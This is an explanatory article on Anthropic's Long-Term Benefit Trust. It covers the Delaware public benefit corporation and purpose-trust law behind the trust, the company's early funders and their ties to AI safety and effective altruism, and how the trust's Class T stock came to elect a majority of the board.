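# Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust: its origins in AI safety and effective altruist networks, its trustees and its powers

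## Boards, public benefit corporations and purpose trusts

Seven former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, the American artificial intelligence company that makes the Claude models, in 2021. In November 2026 it sold shares to the public on the Nasdaq, in what Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* described as a record offering. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. Unusually, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects some of its directors. Anthropic announced the trust in September 2023 with five trustees, including Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend), and Jason Matheny, chief executive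 of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute.

The trustees choose some of Anthropic's directors, but they do not sit on the board or run the company. Whether this arrangement can hold back commercial pressure depends partly on who the trustees are and partly on fairly ordinary company law in Delaware, where Anthropic, like most large American companies, is incorporated.

### What a board decides and who elects it

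The Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter places a corporation's business under the direction of its board, unless the certificate of incorporation (the charter it files with the state) provides otherwise. In practice the board appoints and supervises the chief executive, who runs the company from day to day. Directors also authorise new stock and declare dividends. A merger or a sale of the whole business starts with the board but usually also needs a stockholder vote.

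Directors act as a body, by default through a majority vote at a meeting where a majority of them is present. One director out of five can challenge a decision and vote against it, but the other four can still approve it. Three out of five can replace the chief executive. The number of seats a group can fill therefore matters much more than whether it has one.

Stockholders elect the directors at an annual meeting. Under the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* subchapter, each share carries one vote unless the charter sets a different ratio. Anthropic's charter now does so for the single share through which its founders hold 50.1% of general stockholder votes. The default method is plurality voting, in which the candidates with the most votes fill the available seats. An unopposed candidate can therefore win with one vote, though The Corporate Governance Advisor (2026)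 reports that nearly 66% of S&P 1500 companies require some form of majority vote in uncontested elections. Under either method, whoever controls more than half of the votes can fill every seat, unless the charter makes special provision for minority stockholders.

The same majority can usually remove a director at any time without showing cause, such as misconduct. If the charter staggers directors' terms, so that only some seats come up each year, stockholders need cause unless the charter waives that protection. Directors who want to keep their seats therefore have reason to consider what the majority wants.

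The Delaware Code's *Stock and Dividends* subchapter allows a company to issue classes of stock with full, limited or no voting powers, so long as the charter sets out the terms. The charter may also give the holders of one class the right to elect particular directors. For example, a hypothetical company with five directors, ten million ordinary shares and a hundred special shares could assign two board seats to the special class in its charter. The holders of the special shares would elect those two directors, even if their shares carried no claim on the company's profits, and the ordinary holders would elect the other three. Only the class that elected a director can remove that director without cause, so the ordinary holders could not remove the special class's directors at will.

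Investors in young companies often get board seats this way. Anthropic said in its announcement of the trust that it created a seat for its later investors at the same time as Class T, the stock through which the trust elects directors. The legal device is old, though the type of holder was new. Such a right lasts only as long as the charter terms behind it, and Anthropic included a provision that lets stockholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent if a large enough majority votes to do so.

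### The duty to balance

Class voting determines who picks a director, but not what the director then owes and to whom. Lawyers have long argued over whether the directors of an ordinary corporation may favour customers or the public at stockholders' expense. Delaware settled much of that question for companies that opt in to its public benefit corporation provisions, which took effect on 1 August 2013, according to H2O's *Public Benefit Corporations*.

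As of August 2026, Section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires the board to balance the stockholders' financial interests against what is best for the people whom the company's conduct materially affects and against the public benefit that its charter names. Anthropic's charter commits it to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

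The section does not weight or rank the three interests. Suppose one board delays a new model for three months of extra safety testing and gives up the revenue it would have earned in that time. Another board, with the same evidence, releases the model at once and spends the revenue on safety research. Both could plausibly claim to have balanced the interests, and a court would have little reason to prefer one decision to the other. Under section 365(b), a balancing decision satisfies a director's duties to the company and its stockholders if the director was informed and disinterested and if someone of ordinary, sound judgment would approve the decision. A plaintiff therefore cannot win merely by showing that a wiser board would have chosen differently.

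Section 365(c) protects directors further. Owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest over a balancing decision, unless the same holding would create one at an ordinary corporation. A director with a large stake in Anthropic can therefore still count as disinterested when weighing safety against revenue. If a director has no conflict, failing to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty for the purposes of directors' liability and reimbursement, unless the charter provides otherwise. This matters because Delaware companies may shield directors from damages for careless decisions, but not for disloyal ones.

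### Who can sue

Section 367 allows only stockholders to sue over the balance, and they must own, individually or together, at least 2% of the outstanding shares on the day they sue. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, the threshold is 2% of the shares or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. The dollar threshold is lower for companies worth more than $100 million.

Anthropic is far above it. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Shares Surge on Nasdaq Debut Reaching 1.44 Trillion Cap* put the company's market value at approximately $1.44 trillion on its first day of trading, 19 November 2026. Two per cent of that is $28.8 billion. On 3 December, with the shares at a record $122.18, CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* put the value at roughly $1.63 trillion, which raises the 2% figure to about $33 billion. Some press valuations are higher because they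 include employees' stock options and restricted shares, whereas section 367 counts only outstanding shares. The alternative threshold is fixed at $2 million, which is about 16,400 shares at $122.18 each.

| Route to a suit under section 367 | At $1.44 trillion | At $1.63 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of outstanding shares | $28.8 billion | about $33 billion |
| Listed company's alternative | $2 million | $2 million |

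The listing therefore changed who could bring such a case. While Anthropic was private, only the 2% test applied, and only a very large investor or a coalition of investors could have met it. Since November 2026, a small fund or one wealthy individual can own enough stock to qualify. Section 367 leaves in place, however, the usual conditions for a derivative suit, which a stockholder brings on the company's behalf. For example, the plaintiff must generally have owned stock at the time of the disputed decision, so a campaigner usually cannot buy shares in response to a bad decision and then sue over it.

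A member of the public who owns no stock cannot sue to enforce the board's balancing duty. Section 367 imposes an ownership test, and section 365(b) separately provides that directors owe no duty to any person on account of that person's interest in the public benefit or the company's effects on that person. Someone injured by an AI system might have another kind of claim, but not one against Anthropic's board for breach of the balancing duty. The opposite rule would be hard to apply to Anthropic because the beneficiary in its charter is humanity.

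Stockholders can also invoke section 367 if they believe that the board has given up too much profit for the sake of caution, and most people with $2 million of Anthropic stock presumably bought it to make money. The duty to balance covers stockholders' financial interests, so these investors can invoke it on the same terms as safety advocates.

At least once every two years, the company must give its stockholders a statement on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of those it affects. The statement must include the objectives the board set, the standards it chose, facts about the company's progress and an assessment of its success. The company need not publish the statement or use an outside standard unless its charter or bylaws require it.

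### Trusts without beneficiaries

In an ordinary trust, one person hands property to trustees, who must manage it for the benefit of others. A parent might leave shares to trustees for two children. If the trustees steal the dividends or neglect the investments, the children can take them to court, and that threat keeps most trustees honest. A purpose trust has no such beneficiaries. Its trustees hold the property to advance a stated aim, and if they neglect that aim, no particular person has suffered a loss.

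English judges treated trusts with this gap as invalid. In the early nineteenth-century case *Morice v Bishop of Durham*, Sir William Grant said of non-charitable trusts, "There must be somebody in whose favour the court can decree performance". ITPA's *The Beneficiary Principle under English law* quotes this as the classic statement of the rule. Charitable trusts are exempt because the Attorney General enforces them. The traditional common law rule is the same in the United States, but Delaware's purpose trust statute overrides it, according to Morris Nichols' *Delaware Trust Act 2025 Legislative Update* (2025), a client note from a Delaware law firm. People have used the statute to maintain collections of cars and guns, and to look after cryogenically preserved bodies. The firm also notes that people increasingly use it to keep a business under the stewardship of a trust.

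A stewardship trust can appeal to a business because, according to the Oregon State Bar (2025), the people who make the decisions do not gain directly from higher profits and so can consider employees and other affected groups over a long period.

A purpose trust has no beneficiaries to hold its trustees to the purpose, so Delaware law gives that role to an "enforcer". The term comes from the Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 103*, which became law on 21 August 2025 and applies to trusts regardless of when they were created, including Anthropic's. A trust's terms can appoint an enforcer. If they don't, or if the last enforcer can no longer serve, the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, can appoint one. By default, a person with an interest in the trust's purpose may ask the court to appoint or remove an enforcer, but a general public interest is not enough. The trust's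 terms can also give one person the exclusive right to enforce the trust.

Morley, Berger and Simmerman, outside lawyers who helped design the Long-Term Benefit Trust, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trust agreement lets the company enforce the trust, along with groups of stockholders who have held a large enough share of the equity for long enough. Both have a legitimate interest in trustees who do their work. But the trust exists to balance the pressure on the company to make a profit, and these parties feel that pressure most. If the trustees became too timid with Anthropic, it's not obvious why Anthropic or its investors would sue to make them bolder.

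### Anthropic's reason for adding a trust

Anthropic's case for the trust starts from externalities, the costs and benefits that a transaction imposes on people who took no part in it. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company for terms that protect them, but the general public cannot. Anthropic expected AI to affect the public on an unusual scale, from economic disruption to threats to humanity, before laws and social norms had adapted.

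Public benefit status allowed the board to weigh those effects, but it did not make directors answerable to the public, and in Anthropic's view it gave them little incentive to use that freedom. Stockholders can elect, remove and sue directors, and companies often pay directors in stock, so every strong incentive favors stockholders' interests. Since the powers to elect and remove directors belong to stockholders, Anthropic created "a different kind of stockholder", one that could vote for certain seats but had no financial stake in the result. The company intended the trust for rare decisions with very high stakes, such as whether to test a model carefully for catastrophic risks or rush it out ahead of a competitor, and did not expect it to interfere in everyday commercial choices.

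The diagnosis fits the statute well, but the remedy is less complete than the reasoning behind it might suggest, because the public does not elect the trustees and cannot sue them. Directors chosen by the trust answer to a handful of people, who were selected first by Anthropic and then by the trustees themselves. The outcome depends heavily on those people's judgment and their willingness to use it against the company.

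### The AI safety community and effective altruism

Many of the people in the trust's history come from two overlapping circles, AI safety and effective altruism. The AI safety community consists of the researchers, funders and organisations that work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, whether through deliberate misuse or because a system pursues aims that nobody intended. Effective altruism is a broader movement whose members use evidence and argument to try to find out how to do the most good. It also supports work on global health and animal welfare, and it funded much early AI safety research. GiveWell, founded in 2007, evaluates charities and recommends a few, mostly in global health. Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell and distributes mainly the wealth of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. It became one of the largest funders of AI safety and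 renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which began in Oxford, runs the movement's conferences and supports its local groups. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, in 2021 to work on the theory of alignment. Many AI safety researchers have no connection with effective altruism, and some dislike the association, but around 2021 the two circles shared many funders, staff and friends.

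## 2021 to early 2023: Anthropic's first funders and the design of the trust

Anthropic put the first version of the trust into the contracts for its first investment round in 2021, when it had no product and planned to concentrate on research. Most of the investors it named in its first two rounds came from the AI safety community or effective altruism. There is good evidence that people in these circles funded the company, but much less that any of them worked on the trust. The outsiders whom Anthropic credits with the design were lawyers.

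### The founders' departure from OpenAI

Anthropic's founders were Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists all seven as current members of the founders' company. They left OpenAI in 2020, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Dario Amodei had been OpenAI's vice-president of research, and his sister Daniela had been its vice-president of safety and policy. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) reported that at least nine other OpenAI employees had joined the siblings by June 2021.

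*Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025) says that the group left OpenAI partly because they worried that the company, under its chief executive Sam Altman, was putting commercial products ahead of safety research. The founders were vaguer when Vox interviewed them in 2023. Daniela Amodei spoke of a different vision for research, and Clark mentioned "stylistic differences". In the remarks Vox quoted, none of them blamed OpenAI's corporate structure.

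They knew that structure first-hand from OpenAI, which had a non-profit parent and capped its investors' profits. *Aligned Restructuring of AI Startups* (2026), a law review article, examines that model alongside Anthropic's trust. According to Vox, Dario Amodei was the main author of OpenAI's charter and championed its "merge and assist" clause. Under that clause, OpenAI would stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and help it instead if the rival came close to building human-level AI first.

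Some of the founders also had personal ties to effective altruism. Vox's reporter wrote that both Amodeis had been interested in the movement's causes for some time, and he recognised Olah and other employees from EA Global conferences. He mentioned no ties for Brown, Clark, Kaplan or McCandlish. Anthropic does not call itself an effective altruist company. In *Empire of AI* (2025), Karen Hao describes many members of OpenAI's safety group as early adherents of the movement, but that group was larger than the seven founders.

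The closest tie was through Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. According to a Wall Street Journal account carried by To Vima, he shared a house with Daniela Amodei, then his fiancée, and her brother Dario. Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder and a friend of Daniela's, visited regularly and tried unsuccessfully to recruit Dario for OpenAI's founding team in 2015. Karnofsky and Daniela later married. Mathews and Goldman report that he sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, so he was a director when she and Dario left to start a competitor.

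Daniela Amodei had also helped to bring Karnofsky together with his main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, who later invested in Anthropic. In a comment under Karnofsky's post *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (2024), Moskovitz thanked her for "luring him to San Francisco" for their first meeting, about fourteen years earlier.

### The first two rounds

CNA dates Anthropic's first two rounds of share sales, called Series A and Series B, to May 2021 and April 2022. Anthropic named the main investors when it announced each round.

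| | Series A | Series B |
|---|---|---|
| Date | May 2021 | April 2022 |
| Amount | $124 million | $580 million |
| Lead investor | Jaan Tallinn | Sam Bankman-Fried |
| Other named investors | James McClave, Dustin Moskovitz, Center for Emerging Risk Research, Eric Schmidt | Caroline Ellison, James McClave, Nishad Singh, Jaan Tallinn, Center for Emerging Risk Research |
| Own seat on the board in July 2023 | One | None |

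Tallinn co-founded Skype, McClave is a hedge fund investor, and Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google. Vox counted Tallinn and McClave as effective altruists and noted that Bankman-Fried, Ellison and Singh at least publicly professed to be. The Vox reporter disclosed that McClave's foundation partly funds his section and that Bankman-Fried's family foundation had given the section a grant.

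Anthropic, AI Business and Vox all name Moskovitz as an investor in the first round. Anthropic listed him as an individual and did not list Open Philanthropy. It did not name him among the investors in the second round.

Most of the money in these two years came from Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX invested $500 million, according to Mathews and Goldman. If all of it went into the second round, it made up about 86% of that round and 71% of the total from both rounds.

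The Series B investors had no seat of their own on the board that Vox described in July 2023, though an investment of that size would often come with one. Besides Dario Amodei as chief executive, the board had one director for the Series A investors, one for the holders of common stock and one from the firm that led the Series C round. Outsiders could not easily tell whether FTX's shares carried ordinary votes. When FTX collapsed in November 2022, a commenter in *If FTX is liquidated, who ends up controlling Anthropic*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought the shares might be entirely non-voting but had not seen Anthropic's governing documents. Those documents would also determine whether Anthropic could restrict who bought the shares from the bankrupt exchange.

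The estate sold its stake in 2024 for $884 million and used the proceeds to repay FTX's customers. The episode mattered for the control of Anthropic mainly because it showed that stock can pass from a sympathetic investor to a stranger within a couple of years, for reasons unrelated to AI. A company that relied on friendly investors to protect its mission would be exposed to this risk. The trust's Class T stock cannot be sold, so the board seats attached to it are not. FTX's collapse cannot have prompted the idea of the trust, because Anthropic had written the first version into the Series A documents about eighteen months earlier. The collapse may have influenced the final terms, but no source shows that it did.

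### Luke Muehlhauser's seat

Luke Muehlhauser was the director for the Series A investors. He had worked at Open Philanthropy since 2015 and led its grantmaking on AI governance and policy. Before that he was executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley that was among the first to argue that advanced AI could threaten humanity.

The seat belonged to the Series A stockholders collectively, not to Open Philanthropy, and no source shows that Moskovitz, one of several investors in the round, picked Muehlhauser for it. The people involved were still closely connected, though this does not mean that anyone acted improperly. Muehlhauser, who represented Moskovitz and the other Series A investors on the board, worked for Open Philanthropy, which Moskovitz largely funded, and Open Philanthropy's co-founder was married to another director.

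Muehlhauser stepped down in 2024 to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy, according to Anthropic's *Jay Kreps appointed to Board of Directors*. Daniela Amodei thanked him for helping the company through its "first phase of growth in line with our public benefit mission". This was a parting courtesy, and we can learn little from it about what he did on the board.

Under the plan that Vox described, the trust would first fill a new fifth seat. It would later gain the right to elect the directors in Muehlhauser's seat, which belonged to the early funders, and Daniela Amodei's, which belonged to the common stockholders, including the founders. These two groups were probably already the most committed to safety. Later, commercial investors would keep their seat, but the trust would elect a majority of the board.

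The arrangement fixed in place a share of the board that would otherwise have depended on who owned the common and Series A stock. Without it, that share could have shifted if the stock was transferred or the founders changed their minds. The change can still be read as modest, since the trust replaced sympathetic directors with other sympathetic directors.

### From committee to trust

Anthropic called the first version of the trust the Long-Term Benefit Committee. The company's public account of the committee is a footnote in its 2023 announcement of the trust. The committee was not due to elect its first director until 2023, so Anthropic spent the two years before then improving the legal structure and considering candidates. This work included "red-teaming", or attacking a plan to find its weaknesses.

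This timing is some of the better evidence that the founders meant to hand over power. Anthropic's first outside investors accepted the committee when they invested, before the company had any revenue to protect, whereas a company that adds a restraint later has to persuade investors who bought on other terms. Daniela Amodei told Vox in 2023 that investors who cared only about returns might have chosen the wrong company, and that Anthropic was open about this when it raised money. But promising in 2021 to hand over power two years later required little sacrifice from the founders, and the first investors would probably have liked the idea anyway.

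The company's stated purpose also changed between the two versions. Zach Stein-Perlman obtained the certificate of incorporation and its earlier versions from Delaware and wrote about them in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. Willison (2026) compared the wording and found that the earliest document, from 2021, committed Anthropic to developing AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Every later version up to 2024 uses "for the long term benefit of humanity" instead. The trust's purpose mirrors the company's, so this edit also determined what the trustees would have to pursue. The new phrase gives more weight to the distant future but is hardly easier for a court to apply.

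In April 2022, when Anthropic had about 40 employees, Daniela Amodei named culture and governance as the company's focus as it grew. Outside lawyers did most of the detailed legal work. John Morley, a professor at Yale Law School, and David Berger and Amy Simmerman, partners at the law firm Wilson Sonsini, were by their own account Anthropic's lawyers in "designing and drafting" the trust. Anthropic confirms their role and also credits other lawyers at Wilson Sonsini, Noah Feldman and Seth Berman of Harvard Law School, and the consultancy Ethical Compass Advisors. Neither account credits anyone else outside the company with the design. Anthropic refers to the people involved inside the company as "our leadership" and does not say which of the founders did the work.

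All of these lawyers advised Anthropic, so the people who drafted the trust took instructions from the company it was meant to restrain. This is normal, because a trust has to be written before it has trustees.

While the lawyers worked, the board looked for trustees, in what Anthropic describes as a year-long process of searching and interviewing. By July 2023 it had five names to give Vox, which suggests the search was under way when FTX collapsed. Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told Vox that the choice was made by the board "and some observers", whom he described as a cross-section of the company's stakeholders. In STVP's *Corporate Structure for Ethical AI* (2024), a talk at Stanford, an Anthropic speaker said the company selected the trustees for their experience, interest and influence in the public benefit sector. The five came largely from non-profits and policy research,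 and several had links to effective altruism.

Anthropic amended its charter to create the trust's stock when it closed its Series C round. That round raised $450 million in May 2023 from investors including Google and the venture capital firm Spark Capital. Vox reported on a leaked pitch deck from that year in which Anthropic sought up to $5 billion to build models that "could begin to automate large portions of the economy".

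### Alternatives the company turned down

Anthropic did not rely on public benefit status alone because, it explained, that status gave directors freedom without much incentive to use it. The speaker at Stanford gave the example of an imaginary future model, "Claude 7", which the company could hold back with less risk of a stockholder lawsuit than an ordinary corporation would face. The trust was meant to supply directors who would want to use that protection.

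The reasons for turning down other structures have to be pieced together from what the founders and their lawyers said about their aims.

A non-profit would have had no stockholders. Morley and colleagues report that the founders thought Anthropic could lead on safety only if it also led in technology and sales, and that they wanted a structure that still let investors make a profit. Kaplan told Vox that safety research was "very, very bottlenecked" by access to the most advanced models, which only well-funded companies could build. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, wrote in *Anthropic Observations* in 2023 that a non-profit would not be getting billions in funding. These arguments are persuasive if safety research needs a company at the frontier. David Krueger, then a computer scientist at Cambridge, rejected that premise, telling Vox that testing may fail to reveal a deceptive system and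 that the leading companies should agree to stop.

Clark thought it "a real weird thing" that the work was not a government project. Vox cited pay as one practical obstacle to making it one. Anthropic advertised $300,000 to $450,000 plus stock for a software engineer with a bachelor's degree and two to three years' experience, while the federally funded Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory offered $120,000 to $144,000 for a machine learning scientist with a doctorate.

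OpenAI had bound itself with a specific promise in the clause that Dario Amodei championed, but Anthropic made no such commitment. Clark said that Anthropic might do something similar if human-level AI seemed close, but that he was not interested in making "lots of commitments like that", because governments ought to make the real ones. The trust changes who elects the company's decision-makers, without requiring the company to do anything in particular. This allows for situations that nobody foresaw in 2021. It also makes a failure harder to spot than a broken promise, because outsiders can rarely see whether a trustee should have objected.

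Anthropic chose to phase in the trust's board seats rather than give it a majority at once, partly so that it could correct mistakes and partly on the theory that a young company runs best with few people to consult. It also had to decide how hard the trust's terms should be to change without the trustees' agreement, which it described as one of the hardest problems in the design. It wanted to prevent "end runs" around the trust but doubted that anyone would get such a structure right at the first attempt, so it included the provision that lets stockholders overrule the trustees.

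### Who can be shown to have shaped it

| Person | Tie to Anthropic or its founders | Evidence of a part in the design |
|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | Led the first round, invested again in the second | No source shows one |
| Dustin Moskovitz | Invested in the first round; met Karnofsky through Daniela Amodei | No source shows one |
| Sam Bankman-Fried | Led the second round | No source shows one |
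| Luke Muehlhauser | Director for the Series A investors | On the board in the year it announced the first trustees; no source shows work on the legal terms |
| Holden Karnofsky | Daniela Amodei's husband and Dario Amodei's former housemate | No source shows one |
| Paul Christiano | Former OpenAI scientist | Became one of the first trustees; no source shows work on the legal terms |

Tallinn and Moskovitz invested in a company whose investment documents provided for the committee. That makes them parties to the agreement, but it does not show that they shaped it. Some investors may also have helped to choose the trustees. Israel did not name the observers who did so, and a "cross-section" of stakeholders could easily include a large funder.

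Karnofsky is the easiest person to suspect of having advised on the trust's design. He had thought about the governance of AI companies for years, had sat on OpenAI's board and was married to Anthropic's president. No source shows that he gave advice, but he may have, since advice within a family often leaves no documents. His documented work for Anthropic began much later and did not concern the trust. According to Mathews and Goldman, he joined the staff in January 2025 and worked on the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules tying the development and release of models to safety measures.

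The safety community therefore probably influenced the trust, but mostly indirectly. Its members funded Anthropic and included many of the founders' friends, and the founders drew on its worries about AI when they decided what the trust was for. This influence did not require outside funders to draft any of the trust's terms.

### Can founders design their own restraint?

The founders' explanation starts from distrust of the incentives that any AI company faces. Israel told TIME that a company gains commercially from having the best model on the market early, but that the longer its researchers can test a finished model, the more confident they can be that it is safe. He said Anthropic did not want to be "railroaded" into launching a model it was unsure of. On this account, the founders were preparing for a time when they or their successors would find it hard to delay a launch.

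Clark, a co-founder, told Vox that he was "pretty skeptical" of corporate governance because companies' incentives are "horrendously warped, including ours". If he was right, the objection applies to the trust too, because the people with those incentives commissioned it, hired the lawyers and decided how quickly its power would grow. Their board then chose the first trustees.

Mowshowitz called the trust "a great move" and thought Christiano was an excellent choice, but he doubted that good intentions could replace a careful analysis of power. He pointed out that Dario and Daniela Amodei held two of the five board votes and needed only one more, so the trust would have to find three directors who would stand together against them. He also asked what would happen in practice if Dario disagreed with the board, and whether the existing board could change the rules. His vote count fits the early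 years better than the finished design, because Daniela's seat was due to pass to the trust. The trustees could choose to elect her again, and his count would then still apply.

Later critics focused on the designers' decision to let a supermajority of Anthropic's investors terminate the trust. Fortune (2026) reported on a Harvard law paper that rated Anthropic's structure above OpenAI's but said this power left the underlying tension unresolved.

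Founders can bind themselves by signing a contract that somebody else can enforce. How firmly it binds them depends on whether the other party is independent and whether the founders can get out alone. Critics can fairly argue that the trust was not independent in the period up to 2023, since Anthropic picked the first trustees itself. Whether the founders could get out alone depended on how many of the stockholders' votes they controlled, which was not public when Anthropic announced the trust.

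The clearest case of restraint in these years came before the trust had any power, including the power to elect or remove directors. Several employees told Vox that Anthropic seriously considered releasing Claude to the public in spring 2022 but decided against it, for fear of speeding up a race between companies. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an engineer there, said that in May 2022 the company had built something as capable as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released that November, and held it back because "we didn't feel we could do it safely". If these employees' accounts of their own employer are accurate, Anthropic gave up the chance to be first in what became a very large market, a month after raising $580 million.

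## September 2023: the powers the trust was given

The trust acquired its legal powers in May 2023, when Anthropic closed its Series C round and amended its charter. The public learned of them in stages, from Vox in July, a company statement in September and the company's outside lawyers in October. The only power with much force is the right to elect and remove a growing number of directors. The trustees can also give advice, ask for information and receive notice of certain plans, but neither the company nor its lawyers described any veto power.

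Anyone can order the certificate of incorporation from Delaware, and Zach Stein-Perlman quoted long passages of it in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* in 2024. But in October 2026 the pseudonymous LessWrong user loops complained in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that Anthropic had still not published the trust agreement, or a voting agreement to which the trust appears to be a party. Much of what outsiders know about how trustees are chosen and what their duties are therefore comes from summaries by Anthropic and by lawyers who worked for it.

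### The Class T stock

Anthropic issued all of the Class T stock to the trust. There were 1,000 shares until September 2026, when the company combined them into one, according to loops. The number of shares doesn't affect the trust's power, because as the only holder it wins every vote of the class.

According to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*, the trust cannot sell the stock and receives no dividends on it. Morley and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the shares did carry some economic rights, though limited ones, and that the financial claim was very small. The trust would therefore lose almost no money if a cautious board brought down the share price.

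The trust chooses a candidate for each of its seats and elects them by voting its stock, without any other stockholder taking part. It can also remove and replace a director it has elected, which gives the director a continuing reason to listen to the trustees.

Both rights apply only to the Class T seats, so the trustees cannot remove a director whom other stockholders elected. Class T stock also generally carries no vote on other stockholder matters, according to the summary of the company's 2026 prospectus in NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*

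The certificate restricts transfers of the Class T stock but exempts the trust's entry into the voting agreement, and loops infers from this that the trust has signed it. Stockholders in private companies often use such agreements to promise their votes to particular candidates. loops thought this one might require the trust to appoint directors in certain ways, and a commenter under Stein-Perlman's post had raised the same possibility two years earlier. It would be strange for Anthropic to create an independent voter and then restrict how it votes, so the agreement may contain milder terms, but confirming this would require seeing its text.

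### How one seat became three

At first, the trust could elect one of the board's five directors. Under the charter, this rose to two and then three as certain dates passed or the company raised certain sums of money. Anthropic promised in its announcement that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years in any event.

The certificate has a name for the day on which the trust gains the third seat, the "Final Phase-In Date". A reader quoted the definition in a comment under *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. It is the earlier of two dates:

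- the close of business on 24 May 2027;
- eight months after the board determines that the company has raised $6 billion in total.

The 2027 date falls four years after the Series C round, which suggests that Anthropic counted the four years from the charter amendment rather than the announcement. But TIME, which had seen the incorporation documents, reported in May 2024 that Anthropic had already passed the relevant fundraising milestones, and that the trust would gain its second seat that July and its third in November. A later comment on *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* confirmed the November date.

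| Seats the trust could fill | Condition | Date met | Vote if its directors stood alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of five | First election planned for autumn 2023 | Autumn 2023; the trust's first choice was announced in May 2024 | Lose 1–4 |
| Two of five | Time or fundraising milestone | July 2024 | Lose 2–3 |
| Three of five | 24 May 2027, or eight months after the board finds $6 billion raised | November 2024 | Win 3–2 |

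The board must have made its finding in about March 2024, eight months before November 2024. Amazon put another $2.75 billion into Anthropic that month, which may have taken the total past $6 billion. If so, the trust got its majority two and a half years early because of money from one of the large commercial investors whose influence it was supposed to balance.

This was probably at least partly intended. When Vox described the plan in July 2023, Anthropic had raised $1.45 billion and, according to its leaked pitch deck, wanted up to $5 billion more over two years. Meeting that target in full would have taken it past $6 billion by about 2025, so the designers had good reason to expect that the fundraising condition would be met first, with 2027 as a backstop. The link to money also fits Anthropic's stated reason for phasing in the trust's power, which was that checks on a company become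 more important as it matures and its effects on outsiders grow.

The eight-month delay gave the trustees time to look for a director, but it also left the existing board in control after the company had taken the money. The board also made the finding that started the delay. A reluctant board might have been slow to make that finding, though only until May 2027.

The Series A investors and the common stockholders each gave up a seat to the trust. Stein-Perlman found in the certificate that the holders of voting preferred stock and of voting common stock would elect the other two directors. Yasmin Razavi, the venture capitalist who led the Series C round, and Dario Amodei presumably held these seats. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that, under the plans in Anthropic's October 2026 listing filing, the founders' new votes would extend to the seats the trust does not control.

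The table gives the dates on which the trust became entitled to fill each seat. The trust did not have to fill them at once, and while a Class T seat was empty, directors chosen by the trust held fewer board votes than the charter allowed.

### Terms, pay and the choice of successors

The trust has five voting trustees and an administrative trustee, a Delaware trust institution that has no part in choosing directors. Morley and colleagues explain that its narrow role is to make sure that Delaware's courts and law govern the arrangement.

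Anthropic's board chose the first five voting trustees. Each serves a one-year term, and the sitting trustees elect their successors. Morley and colleagues compare this to how the directors of a non-profit hospital appoint new directors. They present the short term as a form of accountability, because the other trustees must regularly reconsider each member. The short term makes it easy to replace an idle or erratic trustee, but it would be just as easy for four trustees to drop a fifth who kept asking awkward questions, within a year and without alleging misconduct.

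Anthropic's executives cannot veto the trustees' choice of successors, according to Vox. However, the trustees must consult the company's directors and chief executive about appointments and consider their views. There is a sensible case for this, because someone who has run a company for years will usually know things about a candidate that five part-time outsiders don't. But it also gives the chief executive a say, though not a vote, in who picks the directors who supervise him. If the trustees aren't confident enough to appoint someone he objects to, he has a veto in practice.

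Trustees receive no equity in Anthropic, but they are paid an amount that Vox reported would be "modest". The money presumably comes from the company, since the Class T stock produces no income. A modest fee that a trustee would lose on leaving is a far weaker incentive than stock that might multiply in value, particularly for people who already have senior jobs elsewhere. Barring equity removes the most obvious conflict of interest, though trustees can still have friends at the company or careers that depend on its goodwill.

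Until the trust could elect a majority of the board, the trustees and the directors could change the arrangement by agreement. After that point, the trustees needed the stockholders' consent instead. The switch makes sense, because once the trustees choose most of the directors, an agreement with the board is partly an agreement with their own appointees. A large enough majority of stockholders could also make changes without the trustees.

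### The trustees' duty and who can enforce it

The trust's stated purpose is wider than safety. It is the same as the company's, and Anthropic wrote that the trust must use its powers to see that the company "responsibly balances" stockholders' financial interests with its public benefit purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. The trustees must therefore consider stockholders' returns too. Morley and colleagues describe the trust's job as making sure that the company combines its pursuit of profit with its mission. This wording led one commenter under Stein-Perlman's post to ask whether trustees have a positive duty to see that Anthropic makes a profit.

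A single bad year probably wouldn't put the trustees in breach, but a duty to balance leaves them open to criticism from both sides. A trustee who voted for directors known to oppose every commercial release would have trouble showing that he had balanced anything, as would one who always elected whomever the chief executive suggested. Between these extremes, the duty gives trustees about as much freedom as Delaware's statute gives directors, and it would rarely determine which of two reasonable candidates they should choose.

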